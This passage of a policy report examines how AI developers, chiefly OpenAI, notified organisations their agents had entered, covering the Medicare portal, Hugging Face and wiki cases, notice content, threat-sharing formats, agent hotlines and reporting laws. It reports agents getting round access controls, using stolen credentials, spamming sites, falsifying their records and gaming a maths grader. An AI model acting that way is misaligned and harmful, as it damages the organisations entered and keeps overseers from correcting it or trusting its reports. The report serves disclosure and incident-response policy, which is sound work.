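The complaint about delay is fair, at least for the 29 days, but the complaint about the route is more debatable. Services Australia had set up the inbox for outsiders to report security problems, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* commits the company to generally following the recipient's own reporting procedure, with security email addresses among its preferred channels. But that policy covers reports of faults in an organisation's software, and OpenAI had to tell Services Australia that OpenAI itself had already used such a fault. OpenAI did explain this in its email, but described the matter as a "security vulnerability"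 and sent the email to a queue for that kind of report. A phone call would have been more suitable, or at least a second message when nobody had answered by the afternoon.

Services Australia bears some responsibility too, since a daily sweep of its inbox should have found the email on the 10th, but the agency's day and a half was a small part of the total delay. A letter sent by ordinary post on 13 August would have arrived well before OpenAI's email.

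OpenAI apologised on 28 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company should have handled its response better and offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. OpenAI also promised a taskforce with independent Australian members. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* says the taskforce will focus on better notification and coordination with the government.

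On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon opened with an apology and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and support laws requiring such reports. He also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". That may have reassured people about the agent, but unsophisticated breaches should also have taken less time to assess.

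Marles at first described the agents' dealings with the other three Australian bodies (the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department) as "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI apologised and named four agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Both statements could be partly true, because an agent can try to break in and obtain only public data. But "entirely normal" was too generous for the institute, at least, because the agent had sought data there that was not public.

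### Why the notices came late

A developer may be late in telling an organisation that its agent entered the organisation's system for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: it does not know about the entry, it knows but is still working out what happened, or it has finished assessing the case but has not told the organisation.

Some of the delays arose because developers did not know that their agents had reached another organisation. This accounts for the nine days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, up to 54 days of the Medicare delay, and at least 182 days in Anthropic's fourth case, between the intrusion in January and its discovery in August. At least the earliest of Anthropic's other three cases seems to have gone unnoticed for eleven weeks. Better monitoring or earlier searches of the records would have shortened these periods, but a deadline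 for notices would not have.

OpenAI probably took 29 days to send its email after recording the Medicare intrusion internally because it had not finished assessing it. Kwon's remark about partial information implies that the company had been waiting for a fuller picture. He had a reason to prefer that explanation, though, and the email's content casts some doubt on it. The email described one method of entry and a few actions, and listed things for which OpenAI had found no evidence. Assessing that much could have taken a month if the case was one of thousands in a queue, but it is hard to see why it would take so long if somebody was working on it.

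OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board in May and June, and this is the clearest case of a developer deciding not to disclose what its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, so they knew something was wrong but not who was responsible. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's addresses on 21 June suggest that some of its staff knew about the activity by then. Reuters reported in September that the company's leaders had known for weeks, while they were dealing with Hugging Face, and had chosen not to disclose it.

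OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction, because the Hugging Face intrusion harmed someone else's security while the wiki activity looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But it objects to OpenAI's claim that no clear reporting standard existed, noting that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

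The distinction helps OpenAI decide which team should investigate, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to tell the site's owner, who had thousands of unwanted posts to clear up either way.

The Google, Meta and Modal customer cases cannot be assigned to any of these causes without knowing when the developer found out. The same is true of an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only after others had made it public, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI already knew about it.

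### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

The search that found the Medicare intrusion grew much larger. In a 30 September update to its page on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stated that it had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Zahn lists the update's criteria for notification in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its systems. It also does so in doubtful cases, such as when it cannot tell whether the data was meant to be public.

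OpenAI groups the activity into five kinds:

- getting round access controls
- using exposed credentials
- inserting queries or commands that a site then carries out
- reaching the internal workings of a running program
- agent spam, meaning posts on other people's websites

The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins. OpenAI says a notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. It also is not a count of everyone affected, because the company was still searching and expected to send more notices, some about events months in the past. Spam is now on the list, so the owner of the German wiki would presumably qualify for a notice today.

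OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records. A broad search and three rounds of AI review narrow the candidates before people look at them. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. A month at that rate would cost about $15 million, or very roughly $150,000 for each of the first 100 organisations. Few other developers could afford such a search, and monitoring the agents while they ran would probably have been cheaper.

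A spokesperson told ITPro that OpenAI reviews cases in order of type and severity, so organisations with minor cases wait longest. That order is sensible if the developer can judge severity from its own records, but it often can't, because only the owner of an exposed password knows how much access it gives, if any.

Kwon said the review goes back to November 2025, but one of the cases OpenAI has since published dates from October 2025. In that case, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet to cite instead. This was far less serious than the Medicare intrusion, but it shows that agents were already misusing outside services before the period under review.

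Meanwhile, outsiders kept finding cases. On 9 September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described a dozen newly identified sites. The owner of such a site may hear about the agents from a journalist before hearing from OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found no other case on the scale of Hugging Face but was still reviewing.

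### What a notice should contain

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the shopping assistant, discovers that one of its agents broke into the spare-parts shop's systems. If Larkfield wrote only "our agent may have accessed your systems", the shop's staff would be alarmed and have almost nothing to look for. The table lists what they would need.

| Item | Example | What the shop can do with it |
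|---|---|---|
| Times | 02:10 to 03:40 UTC on 3 March | Save the logs for those hours before the system deletes them |
| Accounts | The login "stock-sync" | Disable it and see what else it did |
| Addresses | Two rented servers | Find connections that Larkfield missed |
| Data touched | About 400 customer records | Decide whether it must inform the customers |
| Credentials | The database password, which the agent saved to a file | Revoke it and check for other uses |
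| Whether activity has stopped | Larkfield ended the run on 3 March and has found no later access | Choose between an orderly repair and an emergency shutdown |
| Contact | A named engineer who answers the phone at night | Ask questions and check that the notice is genuine |

The notice should identify the password without including it, so that other people who can read the shop's email can't use it. Larkfield should also distinguish what it has checked from what it assumes. "We found no later access" is weak reassurance if Larkfield searched only one agent's transcript, because agents can pass credentials to one another, as OpenAI's did in July.

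The recipient also needs a way to check that the message is genuine, because a stranger who claims to have broken into a company and asks its staff to get in touch looks very much like a fraudster. The shop should be able to call a number on Larkfield's own website and reach someone who knows about the case.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia met these standards fairly well. OpenAI described how the agent got in, listed what the agent had read and created, reported no evidence of continuing access, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia still took until Tuesday to confirm the weakness. More technical detail in the first message might have saved some of that time, but emailing a working method of attack to a shared inbox would also have been risky.

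### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

The case for waiting is that early notices will often be wrong. A developer that reports every suspicious line in its records will send many organisations looking for intrusions that never happened. Some recipients will shut down services they need, and others will learn to ignore the sender and may then miss a serious warning. Officials can also repeat a mistaken first account in public and have to correct it later.

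Prompt notice gives the victim a better chance of saving evidence before it is deleted. If an organisation kept its logs for 60 days (an illustrative figure, not a claim about Services Australia), logs from 19 June would last until 18 August. A notice on 12 August would have left six days to save them, and one on 10 September would have come 23 days too late. Stolen credentials also stay usable until somebody revokes them, and other intruders can exploit the same weakness until somebody fixes it.

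Invented figures can illustrate how many false alarms are tolerable. If checking a false alarm costs the recipient $2,000 in staff time, and a month's delay in a real case costs it $20,000 on average, ten false alarms cost as much as one late notice. Early notice is then worthwhile when the chance that the case is real is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A developer that waits until it is 90% sure is far too cautious under these assumptions. Where the likely harm is only a few junk posts, delay might cost $500, and the threshold rises to 80%.

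The calculation leaves out recipients' fatigue, which gets worse with every trivial notice. Most of the organisations on OpenAI's list have probably received only one notice, so they have had little chance to grow tired of them. Fatigue is more likely at large hosting companies and national cyber agencies, which could hear about hundreds of cases from several developers. They might reasonably ask for minor cases in a weekly batch, as long as developers still phone about serious ones.

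Ordinarily, another reason to hold back is that the intruder may find out. This hardly applies when the intruder is the developer's own agent and the developer has stopped it.

So it is usually better for the developer to send two messages. It sends the first as soon as an intrusion looks reasonably likely, giving the times, the systems involved, any credentials at risk, a contact, and what it has not yet established. It sends the second when the assessment is complete, either to report the findings or to withdraw the warning. For the Medicare portal, a first message on 12 or 13 August could have said that an agent appeared to have run commands on the server on 19 June, and that OpenAI did not yet know what data the agent had read. That would have been enough for Services Australia to save its logs and take the portal offline if it wished.

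### What developers have promised

After the wiki case, OpenAI promised a standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on individual cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or safety limits a developer intended. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public.

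Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face intrusion would have been treated as a complex case.

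As a result, the framework is least demanding in the cases where an outside organisation most needs to hear quickly. OpenAI could reply that such cases take longer to investigate and that publishing too early could expose a victim that has not yet repaired its systems. Those are good reasons to delay a public report, but not a private message to the victim. A twelve-day limit on private notices, running from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to write to Services Australia by 28 August, 13 days before it did.

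Kwon's promise to the Australian inquiry of immediate notice followed by updates comes closer to what victims need. But it is an executive's statement to one country's parliament, and its value depends heavily on what "immediately" means. If it means as soon as a reviewer first records a suspected intrusion, the promise would have given Services Australia notice four weeks earlier. If it means once OpenAI has finished its assessment, the company could keep the promise and still repeat much of the delay.

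The framework binds only OpenAI. The company says it hopes other developers will adopt similar standards, and it plans to work with them and with outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria. Anthropic has said that it notified those affected by its fourth case, but that statement doesn't commit it to a time limit for future notifications.

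## How can victims and developers share what they know before the source is found?

On 14 July 2026, the day after it shut the intruder out, Hugging Face had logs, network addresses and a list of stolen credentials, but it did not know which company to ask about them. Several developers could have trained the model, and any of their customers could have been running it. Volunteers who traced agents' posts across public websites in September had the same problem. They could read what the agents had written, but nobody had linked most of the newly found sites to a company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

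Before the source is found, a victim can send its evidence to organisations that might recognise it and ask them to search their own records. It can use several existing channels, though most were built for other purposes.

### Where a victim can send its evidence

| Channel | What it usually carries | Who receives it | Why it may not reach the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector sharing centre | Indicators of compromise, warnings | Member companies in one industry | The developer may not be a member |
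| National cyber agency | Victims' reports, public alerts | Agency staff and those they warn | The agency may not think to ask developers |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models | The developers that signed | Most victims are not members |
| AI incident database | Accounts of harm, mostly published ones | Usually anyone | Entries often appear after the source is known |
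| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | A flaw in a product | The product's maker | The maker may know nothing about the intruder |

Sector centres, which Americans call information sharing and analysis centres, date from the late 1990s. A bank that sees a suspicious address sends it to the financial centre, which passes it to other banks, often without naming the sender. Hugging Face would fit best in the information technology centre. A report sent there in July would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had received it and passed it to the people running its tests.

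The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. A member could have asked the right companies very quickly, but Hugging Face was not a member and would have needed one to ask on its behalf.

A national agency can ask every developer the same question without revealing who raised it. In Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Tatyana Bolton, who heads a coalition of industrial security companies, argues that companies' reports let American agencies spot large campaigns and warn other potential victims. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now sends fewer alerts. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies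 exchange threat data, blames budget and staff cuts.

The channels for reporting flaws in AI models are no easier to use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* finds that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that different channels collect different information. Researchers who do report a flaw often tell only one developer, even when others have the same problem, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which recommends a central organisation to pass reports on. Reporting is even harder for the victim of an unidentified agent, who, unlike a researcher testing a chatbot, doesn't know whose system it is.

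A proposal from August 2026 comes closer to what such a victim needs. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The records may matter more than the disclosure, because a developer can't answer a victim's question from logs it has deleted. The draft would bind only companies that join.

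### What a vulnerability report leaves out

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. A typical report names the product and version, describes what an attacker could do, and explains how to reproduce the flaw. The maker can fix the flaw without knowing who has exploited it.

OpenAI used this channel on 6 July to tell JFrog about the flaw that had given agents administrator rights over its package store. In its account of that day, OpenAI does not say whether it also told JFrog that AI agents had found the flaw and used the access for more than a week. JFrog's other customers would have had good reason to want that information, because a flaw found in a laboratory can often wait for the next scheduled update, but one that agents have already exploited calls for an immediate search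 for unfamiliar administrator accounts.

A complete report on 6 July might have helped after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. JFrog, an outside company, would have known that agents had taken over a machine during a security test, and somebody there might have recognised the description. To share this, JFrog would still have needed OpenAI's permission, or a contact at Hugging Face willing to listen to a guess. The report could not have warned Hugging Face of the intrusion itself, which was still five days away on 6 July.

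Public records of software flaws do not normally name the attacker either. Most publicly known flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue, and one of the flaws that agents exploited on 9 July later received one. The US cyber agency also lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

### One indicator as a record

Suppose the spare-parts shop finds an unfamiliar hostname, "pkg-store-7.corp.internal", in files an intruder left behind. The shop can describe the hostname in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that lets different companies' security software read the same record. The table shows the pattern and the marking in simplified wording.

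| Field | Value | What it tells the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | The record describes something to look for |
| pattern | Domain name equals pkg-store-7.corp.internal | What to search for |
| valid_from | 3 March 2026, 02:10 UTC | When the indicator starts to apply |
| indicator_types | unknown | The shop cannot say whether the machine is hostile |
| confidence | 70 | How far the shop trusts its own data, out of 100 |
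| description | Found in the intruder's files. May belong to another victim. Do you recognise it? | What the shop wants to know |
| marking | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Who may see the record |

The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets recipients share it with people who need it in their own organisation and among its clients, and the "strict" version excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within a wider community, such as a sector, and clear sets no limit. Recipients follow these limits by convention, as no software enforces them.

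The message's colour affects whether the shop gets an answer. A red message might go no further than the person who reads the security inbox, who has probably never heard of the machine. Strict amber lets that person forward it to the team that runs model tests. Green would reach more people who might recognise the name, but would also increase the risk of a leak.

A recipient that finds the hostname in its own logs can reply with another kind of STIX record, a sighting, that gives the time and place. But the format suits warnings better than questions, because many companies feed indicators straight into their firewalls, and the request in the description field is only text for a human reader. If the shop circulated the address of a hijacked machine this way, some recipients might block its innocent owner without anyone reading the description.

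### If Hugging Face had asked on 14 July

No published account describes a query of this kind in July, so what follows is inference. A hypothetical query from Hugging Face to the large developers on 14 July could have included the hostname of OpenAI's package store, the name of the account at Organization 1 where the agents kept stolen material, and hashes (digital fingerprints of text) of the stolen credentials.

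| Item | Where OpenAI could have found a match | What could have prevented a match |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | Its own list of machines | Hugging Face had not found the name yet, or the query reached people who did not know the research network |
| Staging account | The store's records of files it had fetched, and the agents' transcripts | Logs that recorded the service but not the account |
| Credential hashes | Messages on the agents' board | The agents had encrypted or split the credentials, or nobody searched the board |

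The hostname was the detail most likely to produce a match. OpenAI could have looked it up in minutes without reading any transcripts. A match would not have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because an intruder who had broken into OpenAI could also have known the name. But OpenAI had rebuilt that same store after a compromise eight days earlier, so either explanation would have given it a reason to investigate.

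Agents had made the store fetch files from the staging account, so that account should also have left traces. A match on the account would have been weaker evidence because its login was public.

The credential hashes could have provided the best proof but would have taken the most work to check. OpenAI held at least some of the stolen credentials, because agents had posted them to their message board on 11 July. To find a 40-character credential from its hash, OpenAI would have had to hash every 40-character run in its records. A gigabyte of plain text contains about a billion such runs. At ten million hashes per second, one processor would need 100 seconds for a gigabyte and about 28 hours for a terabyte, and many processors could share the job. The search would have missed any credential the agents had encrypted or split, but one match would have been enough.

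The wording of the question could have mattered more than any of these items. If Hugging Face had based its query on its two published theories, that the agents used a bypassed hosted model or an open-weight one, it would have asked providers to check their customers. OpenAI could have searched its customer records thoroughly and honestly answered no, because the agents were running in its own research environment. Victims should therefore ask developers to search their internal tests as well.

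A match on 14 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face's data, but it would have given OpenAI five days to stop the tests before agents regained control of its package store on 19 July. Asking would have taken comparatively little staff time, ten working days in total if twenty developers had each spent half a day on the question.

### What hashing protects

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. A victim can therefore send the hash of a stolen credential to twenty companies. A company that already holds the credential can recognise the hash, but the others can't work out the credential from it.

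This protection fails when the original text is easy to guess. There are about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older, still common kind (IPv4), so a recipient making ten million guesses per second could hash them all in about seven minutes and see which one matched. Account names, email addresses and many passwords that people choose themselves are guessable too. A random credential of 40 letters and digits is safe because there are about 5 × 10^71 possibilities.

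Victims should revoke credentials before circulating their hashes, so that a recipient who recovers a credential from its hash cannot use it. The participants also have to agree on the exact text to hash, because one extra space produces a different hash.

Organisations that compare guessable items can add a secret key to the calculation. This stops outsiders from testing guesses, but not other participants, who all know the key. A stronger method is private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the items on both organisations' lists. A dishonest participant could still fill its list with guesses, so each side has to limit how many items the other may submit. Both sides also need the software ready before an incident.

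Whatever form of hashing is used, a developer that confirms a match admits that it holds a credential stolen from somebody else.

### Why organisations hold back

A victim may fear that sharing evidence will show its customers, insurers and future opponents in court how weak its defences were. A developer has more at stake, because its reply may be used to prove that its agents caused the intrusion and when its staff found out. This legal risk is probably the hardest obstacle to sharing. It can even discourage a developer from searching, although a company that avoids looking may later face a claim of wilful blindness.

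Legal privilege is another common reason for withholding information. Companies often have lawyers direct an investigation so that its findings stay confidential if somebody sues. OpenAI used outside counsel in July, assisted by experts including CrowdStrike. Privilege protects lawyers' advice and analysis but generally not the underlying facts, so a company can usually share a hostname, for example, while keeping the lawyers' report private.

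Competition law makes rivals nervous about exchanging any information. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat data were unlikely to break that law. A list of hostnames fits that description much better than a discussion of unreleased models' capabilities, which might come up when developers compare what their agents did.

Police may ask a victim to keep quiet while they gather evidence, and asking many organisations about the intrusion may alert a human attacker. A victim that doesn't know whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent acting outside its developer's control can ask a national agency to make the first enquiries. The victim should not use an email system the intruder may be reading.

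Most of these objections are much stronger against a full incident report than against three items and a question. The query in the July example would have revealed that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion, which it announced two days later anyway.

### The American law that protects sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the federal government or one another. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and guards against loss of legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The privilege rule covers only information given to the federal government, so a company that writes directly to a rival can't rely on it.

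Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and recipients don't have to act on what they receive. Companies are protected only if they follow the Act's privacy rules, which require them to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The account at Organization 1 belonged to an innocent user, but its name was directly related to the threat because the agents were using the account.

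The hostname, account and hashes would probably count as indicators, because the Act's definition covers how an intruder controls machines and what information it takes. It is less clear whether an agent's written reasoning would count. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that the law would benefit from an update.

The Act protects only the sharing of information, so a developer that admits its agents broke in can still be sued over the break-in. The law therefore helps victims who ask for information more than the developers who ought to provide it.

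Congress has also left the Act's future uncertain. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025 and again briefly in early 2026. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until 30 September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared data during a lapse could not have known that the renewal would be retroactive. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December 2026, which was still its expiry date when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on 23 November.

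Long-term renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries are asking for an extension to 2035.

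The lapses seem to have done limited harm so far. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found little apparent effect from the 2025 lapse, and Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing. However, he suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would matter for AI developers, many of which have much less practice at sharing than banks do. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say that the Act's expiry would also put at risk Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new AI security clearinghouse, in which companies and agencies find and patch flaws together.

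### Hotlines for agents

An agent may know things that neither the victim nor the developer's staff know. In July, the agents on the message board knew they were attacking Hugging Face ten days before OpenAI's staff did. If one of them had told a person, that person could have warned both companies. In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposed incident reporting that agents could use, and two such services opened in September 2026.

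Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the July intrusion, built the AI Contact Hotline. It is meant for agents that can do little online beyond fetching web pages, so an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. The AI Agent Hotline is for agents with full internet access. They can submit a report from a command line and choose to make it public. People can also use both services, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*.

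The best evidence that agents would report one another comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind in which researchers gave 100 agents 71 hard mathematics problems. One agent found a way to submit answers without solving anything, and the trick spread until the group had "solved" 34 problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the false proofs, warned their peers and complained to the organisers. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas* reports that the objectors eventually outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. When nobody responded to their complaints, they used a bug-reporting tool to reach a human.

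Agents in the July intrusion were less inclined to report than those in the experiment. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. According to Cadena 3, only five or six of them considered reporting what was happening, and none did. Those five or six are at most 0.5% of the agents, compared with 24% in the experiment.

DeepMind's researchers had told their agents to follow the rules or risk losing their reward, and the platform had a reporting tool. The July agents, by contrast, expected cheating to earn them a reward, and neither hotline existed yet. A hotline would have given the few hesitant agents a way to report the cheating, but it would not have dissuaded the hundreds that knowingly joined in.

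Early use of the hotlines reveals little. By about mid-September they had received three reports from agents, two of them about Hugging Face, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. The July intrusion had been public for two months by then, so reports about it could not have served as an early warning. The AI Agent Hotline offers text that people can paste into their agents' instructions, telling the agents to report signs of unauthorised access, so a report may show only that an agent did as its user asked.

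Agents already contact outsiders, even without a hotline. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two such emails and called them "vaguely coherent". One sender claimed to be a Claude agent with a server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. A hotline would at least direct such messages to someone expecting them.

The main objection is that reports may be wrong. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* points out that an agent can misread what it sees and that somebody may manipulate a report, so people have to verify each one. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents witness a real intrusion and 24% of them report it, while 0.1% of the others raise a false alarm. The hotline receives 24 true reports and about 100 false ones, so roughly one in five is genuine. Reviewers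 could manage this if each report named a target and a time they could check. It would be much harder if someone set up thousands of agents to send accusations.

Developers also have a security reason to refuse an outside hotline. An agent in a sealed test can reach one only if the developer leaves a connection open, and the agent could use that connection to send a stolen password in a web address as easily as a complaint. Cadena 3 notes that Greenblatt's design adapts the method agents used to write on the German wiki. A developer could avoid the risk of leaks by running a hotline inside its own network, but the victim would then depend on the developer to pass the warning on.

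## What does the law require to be reported, to whom and how soon?

A company that suffers an intrusion may have to file several official reports within days, even if it does not know who was responsible. A developer whose agent got in may have to tell a regulator, but none of the main laws on AI developers requires the developer to tell the affected company.

The first four rows of the table cover organisations that suffer intrusions, and the last four cover AI developers.

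| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Duty to tell the organisation entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Covered organisations, including many cloud providers and central government bodies | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National authority or response team: early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Not applicable |
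| GDPR (EU) | Whoever decides how personal data is used | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority: 72 hours | Only on a contractor that handles its data |
| CIRCIA (US) | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | The cyber agency CISA: 72 hours, once the final rule is in force | Not applicable |
| Securities rules (US) | Companies with listed shares | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Public filing: four business days after the company decides that it matters | Not applicable |
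| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | EU AI Office: "without undue delay" | None |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Providers that signed it | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office: five days for a breach, two to 15 for other harms | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days | None |
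| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | State office: 72 hours | None |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved the target to May 2026, so a company should check whether the rule is in effect before relying on its 72-hour reporting deadline.

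The Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, a developer may also amend its first report, and the state may review reports from the public, so a victim that suspected an AI developer could report the incident to the state.

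### Applying the laws to two intrusions

In the first case, an agent enters a company's production systems without causing physical harm, as happened to Hugging Face. In the second, an agent opens non-public files on a government website, as in the Medicare case. The table assumes each law covers the country concerned.

| Law | Company's production systems | Files on a government website |
|---|---|---|
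| NIS2 | Clear duty if the company is covered and severe disruption was possible | Depends on whether reading the files counts as significant |
| GDPR | Clear duty if personal data was at risk | None without personal data |
| CIRCIA | Depends on the final rule | Depends on the final rule; US federal agencies report under another law |
| Securities rules | Clear duty if the company is listed and the incident matters to investors | None |
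| AI Act | Depends on "serious incident" and on whether the model is on the market | The same |
| Code of Practice | Probably a duty, depending on "serious" | Depends on "serious" |
| SB 53 and RAISE | None for losing control of a model; possible if the model deceived its developer | The same |

A victim's duty to report changes little when the intruder is unknown. The EU's detailed rules for cloud providers under NIS2 cover successful unauthorised access that is "suspectedly malicious" and could cause severe disruption. A company facing an unknown intruder with administrator rights has good reason to suspect malice, so it should report at once. Reporting would still have been right even if it later turned out that nobody meant any harm.

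Hugging Face's duties are less certain. NIS2 applies only if its hosting falls into a covered category. The GDPR applies if the five customer datasets or the search records contained personal data about people in the EU. The American securities rules did not apply, because Hugging Face was a private company in July.

The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intruder that copies source code and passwords may cause none of these. The Code of Practice is clearer because it names cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches.

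The AI Act generally excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, and most of the July agents ran on an unreleased model of this kind. The best basis for claiming that OpenAI owed the EU a report is therefore the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling. The claim would be much weaker if all the agents had run on the unreleased model, even though the intrusion would have been just as damaging.

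Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. Some of the July agents did falsify their records, but the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and small trial edits to a transcript may not be enough.

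The Medicare case falls under Australian law. The federal privacy law requires notice when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached any personal information. If the agent reached none, the privacy law did not require Services Australia to give notice, and no law in the table clearly required OpenAI to do so.

### Who has to tell the organisation entered?

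All the developer laws above have the suspected gap. They require developers to report to governments, but not to contact the organisation their agent entered. The GDPR has a precedent for such a duty, since it requires a contractor that suffers a breach to tell the client whose data it holds. That duty does not cover these intrusions, because an AI developer is not a contractor of the company its agent breaks into.

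One reason may be that governments designed these laws to learn about dangerous models. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the policy goal first among seven features that distinguish reporting systems. A 15-day deadline is soon enough for a regulator studying how control fails, but too late for a victim whose passwords have been stolen. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a government body, which excludes notifying victims.

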